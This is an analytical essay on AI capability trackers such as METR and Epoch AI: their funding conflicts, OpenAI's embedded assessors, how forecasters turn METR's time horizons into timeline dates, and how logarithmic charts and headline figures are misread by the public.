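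The rules also need to cover people who change jobs. METR's founder, Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025, Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and sells training environments to AI developers. Experience at a developer helps an analyst understand how models are made, but an analyst who hopes to join a developer, or sell to one, has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Better pay won't fully solve this. Barnes notes that METR competes with developers for the same researchers and that its fundraising limits its recruiting.

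The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR helped launch, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce, requirement 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. This makes evaluators easier to compare, but doesn't by itself limit how much a developer can pay them.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. They are mainly studying safety, but such arrangements also affect trackers, because outsiders can measure unreleased models only on terms the developer accepts.

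Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. Participants need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will get the unredacted report.

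Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement, under which OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

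OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is generally a minimum wait before someone moves between a company and an organization that checks it. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay is reasonable for a security flaw but would be hard to justify for an estimate of how capable a model is.

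Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think OpenAI's program falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce agrees that its access isn't "employee-like".

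### The charge that trackers flatter developers

Some of the best evidence that trackers are not fully independent of AI companies comes from METR. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and private information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed the project. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

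METR let companies withdraw without the public finding out, which is a bigger problem than leaving out a weak claim, a normal part of editing. Four companies appear in the report, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and then withdrew because the results looked bad. Still, the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

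Arena faced a more direct version of the charge in 2025, when researchers from several universities and from Cohere, a competing developer, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Private testing lets a developer pick the variant with the best score. If 27 equally good variants had ratings that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points above the average. New votes after release would gradually remove this chance gain, but not the advantage of choosing the variant that best suits voters' tastes. Arena replied that any developer could run such tests.

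Trackers have also published much that developers wouldn't like. METR called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate and told readers that Anthropic had redacted important material from its November assessment. Epoch AI reported the lower score for o3 and found that six leading models couldn't yet automate its own staff's work. The charge is also weaker for data that developers don't control, such as satellite images and customs records.

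### The charge that worried funders want alarming results

METR openly states its belief that humanity could lose control of AI systems and that the world needs early warnings. Coefficient Giving's large AI safety budget reflects similar concerns. A funder with such views can influence the public record without changing any numbers, by paying for some measures and not others, and nobody can examine the trackers that were never funded.

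The choice of headline number can have a similar effect. METR's best-known figure is the 50% horizon, and the much shorter 80% horizon would look less dramatic. METR's ordinary tasks are also easy to check, which is the kind of work AI does best. The internal OpenAI and Google records that Naam used give far shorter horizons, and neither company depends on grants from people worried about AI risk.

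But METR has good technical reasons for both choices. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to broken tasks, and automatic scoring lets METR run the same test on many models. METR also publishes the 80% horizon and the models' poor results on tasks that require judgment.

METR's best-known result after the time horizon is a randomized trial that found AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers slower. METR would be unlikely to have publicized this if it wanted only alarming results. Epoch AI's staff are divided on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and former staff founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, a goal that a funder worried about AI risk would be unlikely to choose.

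### What evidence would count

Bias toward developers and bias toward funders would mostly distort capability charts in the same direction. A developer that wants customers and a funder that wants people to take AI risk seriously could both welcome a chart showing very fast progress. Evidence that a tracker is independent of developers therefore doesn't show that its growth rates are unbiased. The two biases would differ in safety assessments, where a developer would prefer a finding of low risk. METR's May review of Claude Opus 4.6 accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its evidence, a result that didn't fully suit either side.

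Published corrections are a better test of bias. A tracker biased toward fast progress would tend to overlook errors that exaggerated progress, so the corrections that others forced on it would mostly lower its estimates. Of METR's recent changes, the correction to its curve fitting lowered recent horizons, while the new task suite raised GPT-5's. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also warns that its trial of AI tools had become unreliable. Some developers had refused to take part or had left out tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the raw data probably understated the benefit. These changes show no consistent pattern, but there are too few of them to rule out bias.

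Open data lets people with other views check the calculations. Fithian and ErnestScribbler both reanalyzed METR's results, and neither overturned the exponential trend. This is good evidence against biased statistics but much weaker evidence against biased task selection, because both used METR's tasks, and METR can't publish all of those without letting developers train on them.

The most convincing check would be a second set of long tasks, built by an organization with different funders and different expectations about AI. If the doubling time on those tasks were close to METR's, the argument that METR's choice of tasks had exaggerated the trend would be much weaker. If it were twice as long, forecasters would have to work out which tasks better represent the jobs they care about, even if both organizations had been honest.

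## How forecasters use the same few datasets

Many forecasts now depend on METR's suite of long tasks, so a second suite would be valuable. One reason forecasters adopted the time horizon is that it has no maximum score. They can choose a task length that matters and extend the trend to estimate when AIs will reach it. As *interpreting the metr time horizons post* explains, they couldn't predict benchmark scores for the AIs of 2027 or 2035, because nobody had built benchmarks hard enough to challenge those AIs.

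### From a horizon to a date

The calculation needs only one formula:

date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the best model had a 50% horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, roughly METR's figure for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and the target is a working month of 167 hours. The target is 10.4 times as long, so reaching it takes log₂(10.4), or about 3.4, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 12 months, until April 2027. At METR's original rate of seven months per doubling, it takes about 24 months.

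At these two rates, the horizon would have reached about 62 or 32 hours by November 2026. Faisal reports that METR's update puts it at a "work week". If that means 40 hours, the new figure falls between the two projections, so restarting from it moves the earliest projected date for a working-month horizon later and the latest date earlier.

| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | Date at 3.6 months | Date at 7 months |
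|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| Working month, 80% success | 4.4 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| Working year, 50% success | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |

The middle row uses METR's average slope, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon. All six dates come from the same measurement, and METR's data can't show which row a forecaster should care about.

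Past data shows how much the doubling time matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave o3, from April 2025, a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. At the paper's headline doubling time of seven months, the best horizon would have been 12 hours in November 2026 and reached 40 hours in November 2027. A forecaster who used that rate would have predicted the 40-hour horizon a year late, when it was only 19 months away. The paper also noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024, and a four-month doubling time would have given 49 hours in November 2026. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so this is only a rough test.

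### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The group's own model predicts when AI will become an Automated Coder, meaning that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

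The modelers originally chose a time horizon that seemed long enough for full coding automation, then estimated the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) needed to reach it. They used that estimate as the model's compute requirement for an Automated Coder.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and their answers lead to very different dates.

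AI Futures Project's assumptions have sometimes moved its dates more than new data has. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from expecting AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated, an effect no tracker had measured. Three months later, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because it assumed that METR's time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5.

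In August the group added two methods that don't need a time horizon. One uses revenue, and the other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, or how much faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. The forecaster takes the part of the uplift above 1, measures how fast it doubles and extends the trend. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the part above 1 is 0.5. If that doubled every six months, engineers would be five times as fast after a year and a half.

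The biggest change came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive. A company with an SAR would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. All the authors now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029.

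Lifland and colleagues' biggest single source was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated a twofold speedup, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI (about 2^0.8). The same calculation for the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, gives speedups of about 1.2 and 2.4, so the input to the new forecast is very uncertain.

They then kept only the runs of their model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for an SAR is February 2027. But even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of so large a speedup by then was less than 4%. Discarding the other runs makes sense if the real world happens to match one of the model's rare fast runs, but the February date has little value if the surprise means that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in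 the model but reached no strong conclusions.

Their simpler methods give later dates:

- Extending Anthropic's graph of how much of its research work AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Another method uses the ECI. Each extra point now seems to add more research speedup than it used to, and extending that trend gives July or December 2027, depending on how much speedup there already was a year ago.

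### Cotra's correction

Cotra's forecasts used METR's horizons more directly. In January 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February. In March Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon on METR's kind of software tasks would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She also restored her estimate of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026, which others had told her was a bit high. She saw no solid trend that would rule it out.

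If the November figure is about 40 hours and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours at the end of December. That is above Cotra's January range but only half her March guess. She knew the February estimate was imprecise, and she had other evidence, including that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Still, she probably raised her forecast too much in March. This is hard to judge because the November suite has different tasks, and METR estimated, rather than measured, how long most of them take humans.

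### Other users of the data

In February 2026, a METR researcher published another timelines model, which forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research. METR describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. If the two models' forecasts agree, that may partly reflect their shared structure rather than their accuracy.

Epoch AI publishes its own extrapolations of capability scores, computing power and revenue. Forecasters can use the ECI trend to predict the next models' scores, but they still have to decide what score would mean that AI can replace a researcher. The revenue trend is a more direct guide to economic impact, but it has the weaknesses that You and Bye admit.

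Expert panels can start from the same trends. The METR pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* begins by saying that, if recent trends hold, agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. Experts who read this first might use it as a starting point, even if they have other evidence.

Prediction platforms can make the dependence stronger by asking about a tracker's figures. To answer well, a forecaster asked whether METR will report a horizon of over 200 hours by the end of 2027, for example, has to predict which models METR will test and which tasks it will use, as well as how capable AI will be. A change of tasks like the one in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, could determine the answer.

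| Forecast | Main data from trackers | An important added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, original model | METR's time horizons | The horizon that full coding automation requires |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic, the ECI | The model's fast runs are right about what happens next |
| Cotra, 2026 | METR's time horizons | The doubling time for the rest of the year |
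| Epoch AI, revenue trend | Developers' revenue | Growth continues at the recent rate |

### How much agreement between forecasts is worth

If several forecasts use the same data, their agreement on a date is weaker evidence than it seems.

This argument requires that forecasts share inputs, and many of the best-known ones do. In November, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores, METR used them to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and the AI Futures Project used METR's estimate to forecast an SAR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people reconsidering their timelines in response to the same METR report. He asks whether they are really "this sensitive to the exact set of points on the AECI graph". His worry is fair, because METR's estimate from those points varied a lot with its assumption about task difficulty.

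The argument also requires that shared errors don't cancel out when people average forecasts. Suppose every forecast has a shared error of typical size S and a separate error of typical size U, and that all these errors are independent of each other. For n forecasts:

typical error of the average = √(S² + U² ÷ n)

Adding more forecasts reduces only the second term. In the table, the shared error is two years and the separate error is three years, so each forecast is off by about 3.6 years. The middle column shows what would happen if the forecasts had the same total error but shared none of it.

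| Forecasts averaged | Typical error, nothing shared | Typical error, two years shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 9 | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 100 | 0.4 years | 2.0 years |

If forecasts share an error of two years, nine of them provide less information than three independent forecasts, and even a thousand would provide only slightly more than three.

Readers can't see this problem in the spread between forecasts, because an error shared by all of them doesn't make them differ. A reader who saw nine forecasts that typically differed from their average by three years could calculate that the average was accurate to within about one year, when the true figure would be 2.2 years.

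How much it matters that forecasters use the same datasets depends on how much error those datasets introduce into all their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's two models gave dates three to five years apart, largely because the group had changed an assumption. If differences like that are typical, forecasters' separate assumptions may cause more error than the data they share.

### Which shared errors matter

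Errors in the level of the horizon have little effect on forecast dates. If every true horizon is 20% shorter than METR reports and horizons double every four months, each date moves later by 4 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8), or about 1.3 months. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered would shift the dates by less than five months. In the formula above, that would raise the typical error of nine averaged forecasts only from 1.0 to 1.1 years.

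Errors in the doubling time matter more, and their effect grows with the distance to the target. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 delays the forecast date by 19 months for a time horizon of one working year, and by about two and a half years for ten working years. The variation of under 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis would shift the date for one working year by only about two months. So the main danger is that METR's tasks are unrepresentative or the trend changes, rather than that METR fitted the line badly.

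A trend can also change almost invisibly at first. Suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months. The next two doublings would finish only 11 days earlier than at a constant rate, a difference no current test could detect. But infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in November 2029. At a constant rate, it would be about 20 working years by then. This is why forecasters with the same chart can reach very different conclusions about what happens after the next year or two.

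The largest errors come from how people interpret the measure. If one forecaster thinks an AI needs a horizon of one working month to automate a job and another thinks it needs ten working years, they disagree by almost seven doublings. Their forecasts then differ by about two years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or four years if it doubles every seven. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal work suggests that the horizon an AI needs on METR's tasks could be much longer than the real tasks in the job.

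Cotra gives a reason it could instead be fairly short. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long software project is much easier to divide, and most projects that take years consist of many smaller pieces. If AI agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could plan a project while others did the pieces, and together they might keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large share of software projects.

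One of her colleagues has therefore proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team rather than one person. The two times have been similar for most tasks in METR's suite so far. For a project that takes one person a year but a team a month, they differ by a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings. At the current doubling rate, the choice of measure alone would move a forecast date by about 13 months.

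Besides the SAR, Lifland and colleagues forecast AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, with a 35% to 65% chance of it arriving before 2028. But Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence about automating AI research, and doesn't show how quickly an automated researcher could produce AI that excels at everything else.

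People who expect a long wait often argue that this step will require data from other fields, which would take time to collect. Tadepalli is right that METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds about this. But it does give them a reason to expect the automated researcher sooner, so they could still forecast earlier dates. Tadepalli doesn't dismiss METR's findings in general, and largely endorsed them in an earlier explainer.

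Lewis's objection that capability scales don't have equal steps applies to both the ECI and the time horizon. A forecaster who switches from one to the other avoids some errors in the data but still has to assume that the next step will be like the last.

### Evidence from outside the trackers

Forecasters also use other evidence. Cotra pointed to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run). These projects would take people weeks or months, which she could tell without METR's curve. The AI Futures Project has added coding uplift and revenue to the evidence it uses because its members saw the weaknesses of time horizons.

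This reply is strongest when the new evidence comes from a different source, but several of the November methods still use information about Anthropic, including its automation graph and METR's assessment. If Anthropic's data exaggerated its progress, the forecasts from those methods would all be too optimistic, even though none of the methods extends METR's original chart.

Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters should have changed their views months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their own pace of development. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 a little below 50% and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. The companies' statements are a separate source from public benchmarks, but they come from people who benefit if investors expect rapid progress.

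Surveys of AI researchers can be more independent. When AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers for their predictions in 2016, neither Epoch AI nor METR existed. Respondents today have probably seen METR's chart, so a new survey would be less independent, though better informed.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives AI's fast progress in mathematics as a major reason he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Errors in METR's task suite or in estimates of how long tasks take people can't affect this evidence. But mathematical proofs, like most of METR's tasks, are easy to check, so a forecaster who uses both could still underestimate how long it will be before AI does work that requires judgment. Revenue is a better check on that error, because customers also pay for work that no program can grade.

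## Widely shared charts and what people conclude from them

Most people see METR's time horizon chart in a post or a news story, and don't read the data or run a timelines model themselves. The accompanying explanation is a sentence or two long and often leaves out the conditions that METR attached.

### From research report to news story

METR published the chart on March 19, 2025, and its tweet about it "took off", according to *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critical article in Gary Marcus's newsletter. After METR added OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April, people began to apply the trend to work far beyond software. Some predicted that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour. METR's data didn't support this, because its tasks were tidy and mostly technical. The prediction also looks premature, since OpenAI's agents were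 still failing more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks in November 2026.

By February 2026 the chart had reached general news. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The chart showed the length of the tasks doubling. In a January note for METR, Thomas Kwa explains that this doesn't double the amount of work people can automate, because the remaining failures tend to be more complex. If an agent used to need ten six-minute corrections and now needs five ten-minute ones, the number of corrections has halved, but the human work has fallen only from 60 minutes to 50.

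The newsletter Natural 20 wrote that Claude Opus 4.6's 14.5-hour horizon meant replacing "nearly two full work days of expert-level labor" in a single session. It left out that the horizon is measured at a 50% success rate. It mentioned only the upper end of the confidence interval, 98 hours, and presented it as a further reason for alarm. After METR (2026) corrected its curve fitting in March, the estimate was about 12 hours and the lower end of the interval was 5.3 hours.

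The chart has also reached policymakers. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of research on AI risks. The explainer says that a policymaker with time for only one indicator should arguably choose this one. Its key message specifies software tasks, but it says that the best models "can solve" tasks that take people eight hours or more, and a reader who stops there won't learn how often the models fail.

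Even careful copies of a chart can change its meaning. Dror Poleg's version of the chart gives the 50% success rate correctly in its notes, but its summary refers to work that AI can complete "reliably". Epoch AI says on its page about METR's horizons that each model's figure is based on the longest task it can complete. By that description, a model that finished one 30-hour task and failed most two-hour tasks would have a 30-hour horizon. Epoch AI then describes METR's curve fitting on the same page, and that method would give the model a far shorter horizon.

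On February 5, 2026, MIT Technology Review published an article calling the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". According to Thompson, Sydney Von Arx, then on METR's technical staff, told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph". Natural 20 wrote that the article had called the chart "misleading", which would put the blame on METR rather than on readers. METR evidently didn't see the article that way, since it recommended it as "particularly nuanced" (METR, 2026).

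The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) compares the chart to a Rorschach test. Optimists took it as evidence that artificial general intelligence was close, people worried about AI safety took it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and some chief executives radically changed their companies' strategies. The first two groups seem to have drawn the same conclusion about timing, though they disagreed about whether the result would be good.

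### How design changes the message

If four models released a year apart had time horizons of 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours, a linear chart 12 centimeters high would show them at heights of about 0.2, 0.75, 3 and 12 centimeters. Most readers would see very little progress for two years and then a sudden jump. A logarithmic chart of the same height, starting at 15 minutes, would show the same models at 0, 4, 8 and 12 centimeters, and the progress would look steady.

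If a fifth model reached 28 hours a year later, annual growth would have dropped from fourfold to 1.75-fold. The linear chart would have to grow by 9 centimeters, as it did the year before, so growth would look just as strong. The logarithmic chart would show the slowdown clearly, because the line would rise by only 1.6 centimeters instead of 4.

The axis also affects how uncertain the estimates look. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. On the logarithmic chart, every error bar extends 2 centimeters up and 2 down. On the linear chart, the first model's error bar is too small to notice, while the fourth's runs from 6 centimeters to 24, which is twice the height of the chart. Cutting that bar off at the top of the chart hides most of the uncertainty about the model readers care about most.

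Switching from 50% to 80% success would make each horizon about a fifth as long, assuming the average slope of METR's success curves. The fourth model's horizon would then be about three hours. The horizon doubles every six months in this example, so the 80% chart would reach each horizon 14 months later than the 50% chart. The trend would be equally steep on a logarithmic axis, and METR finds very similar trends at both levels. The choice of success rate therefore changes estimates of what AI can do today much more than estimates of how fast it is improving.

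The appropriate success rate depends on the use. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that a 50% success rate is very useful to a developer who checks every result and discards the failures. If the output goes straight to customers, a company might need 95% to 99.9%.

Poleg's chart shows only the record at each date, so its line can never fall. This makes it useful for judging the best available AI, but not the model a typical company uses. Overestimates are also more likely to set records. If two models are equally good and METR happens to overestimate one of them, the overestimate becomes the record.

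### How people read exponential charts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, newspapers and governments published many charts of exponential growth, and researchers tested how people read them. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, randomly assigned 2,074 US residents to see deaths plotted on a linear or a logarithmic scale. Participants had to say in which of two weeks deaths had increased more, answer a similar question about an invented infection and predict total deaths a week ahead. The regression results imply these percentages:

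| | Logarithmic chart | Linear chart |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about COVID-19 deaths | 41% | 84% |
| Correct about the invented infection | 10% | 92% |
| Accurate prediction | 30% | 41% |
| Unreasonable prediction | 64% | 53% |

People with logarithmic charts were right less often than the 50% they would have scored by picking one of the two weeks at random, so confusion alone doesn't explain their answers. Many probably read the height of the line as a number of deaths. The line climbed more in the earlier week, when deaths were growing by a larger percentage, although more people died in the later week.

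Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) recommended the opposite in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented outbreaks and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. People generally guessed too low. When cases grew by an average of 31% a day, estimates made with logarithmic charts were close to correct, and at 34% they were better than those made with linear charts. For faster outbreaks, people did worst with a linear chart whose axis extended far above the data, which made the early growth look flat.

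The two results can be reconciled because the experiments set different tasks. Romano and colleagues' first two questions were about amounts, which a linear chart shows directly. Hutzler and colleagues asked people to continue a trend, which is easier when it is nearly a straight line. They also explained logarithmic scales to their volunteers first. Romano and colleagues showed people charts much like those in the news, so their experiment is the better guide to how people read charts that spread online.

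People may not know whether they need an explanation of logarithmic scales. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) tested 132 participants on five chart designs for very large ranges of values and found little or no correlation between their performance and how familiar they said they were with such scales.

These experiments suggest that a logarithmic axis is the right choice for showing a steady doubling time in METR's chart, but that many readers will misjudge the amounts. They may think the increase from 4 hours to 16 was no bigger than the one from 15 minutes to an hour.

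Misreading a chart doesn't necessarily change people's opinions. In early April 2020, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues showed 2,500 Canadians a linear chart of COVID-19 cases, a logarithmic one or no chart (*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, 2020). The three groups were about equally supportive of staying at home and expected restrictions to last about equally long. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds or seen many such charts.

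Romano and colleagues also reported effects on policy preferences, but these are much less convincing than the effects on understanding. The two groups gave almost the same answers about closing businesses, wearing masks and paying a tax to fund masks. Differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how well people had understood the charts. Since the type of chart strongly affected understanding, the adjustment itself could have created these differences.

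### Whether AI charts change timelines

There is little direct evidence that AI charts change what the public believes about timelines. A good test would randomly assign people to see METR's chart with a linear or logarithmic axis, at 50% or 80% success, or no chart, and then ask when they expect AI to do most jobs. The pandemic studies are only a rough substitute. Many people probably have weaker opinions about AI timelines than they had about lockdowns in April 2020, so a chart might influence them more.

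The available evidence is mostly anecdotes about people who follow AI closely. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that very fast progress might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, which Greenblatt considered faster, but not by much. This counted against very short timelines. Half a year later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 moved Cotra toward shorter timelines.

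These cases show that METR's numbers can move an expert's forecast in either direction. They are much weaker evidence about people who only glance at the chart, who might remember that the line goes up and not check whether a new point is above or below the trend. The Star's report about chief executives is also weak evidence of the chart's influence, since the executives could have changed their strategies because of sales pitches, competitors or their own experience with AI.

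### Whether the chart's fame has helped

The best argument for the chart is that the trend was real and many people would otherwise have missed it. Someone who extended the original seven-month doubling time to November 2026 would probably have guessed too low, but would have been much closer than someone who assumed AI would stay at the level of early 2025. Even Naam, who thinks the chart badly misleads people about real work, calls many predictions by its makers and other forecasters "stunningly accurate".

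One well-supported objection is that the chart gives a false impression of precision. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and Kwa admitted he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He thinks it is pointless to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, but news stories about each new record encourage that comparison.

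Another objection is that the chart draws attention away from other measures, so someone who knew only the chart would be surprised that such capable models struggled with menus and buttons. In an article on the chart's fine print, Epoch AI noted that people score about 73% on OSWorld's simple computer tasks, taking a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon for software corresponds to 3 to 7.5 minutes for visual computer use.

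It is harder to show that the chart displaced better information. Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, sees its "memetic energy" as a sign that even experts can accept flawed research if it makes a popular story look rigorous. So many forecasts depend on METR's data that his view has some support. But the internal records from OpenAI and Google that now complicate the evidence weren't public when the chart became famous, and many people who shared it might otherwise have seen no data at all.

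### What the trackers have changed

METR opened a dedicated page for its time horizons on February 6, 2026, the day after MIT Technology Review's article appeared, though it had probably started work on the page earlier. The page gives the horizons at both 50% and 80% success. It also plots each task as a point colored by the model's success rate, so readers can see failures on short tasks. METR rejects the most common misreadings in a list of questions and answers, including the idea that an eight-hour horizon means AI can automate all jobs.

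Kinniment and colleagues went further in the November update, warning in its title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". They also included a second index and an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. In October, Fithian had recommended interpreting horizons together with diagnostic plots.

METR describes some results on judgment tasks in words instead of hours. Newsroom America reports that METR describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". Such descriptions are hard to turn into a dramatic curve, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish.

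Epoch AI's new ranges for its capability index came from a change in statistical method rather than complaints about misread charts. They should still discourage people from treating a one-point lead as meaningful.

Such improvements help people who visit the trackers' own pages but do less for someone who sees a screenshot or a headline. Faisal's article on the November update was still titled *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which mentions neither software nor the success rate. METR could reduce this problem by printing "software tasks, 50% success" in large type inside the chart, where most screenshots would include it.
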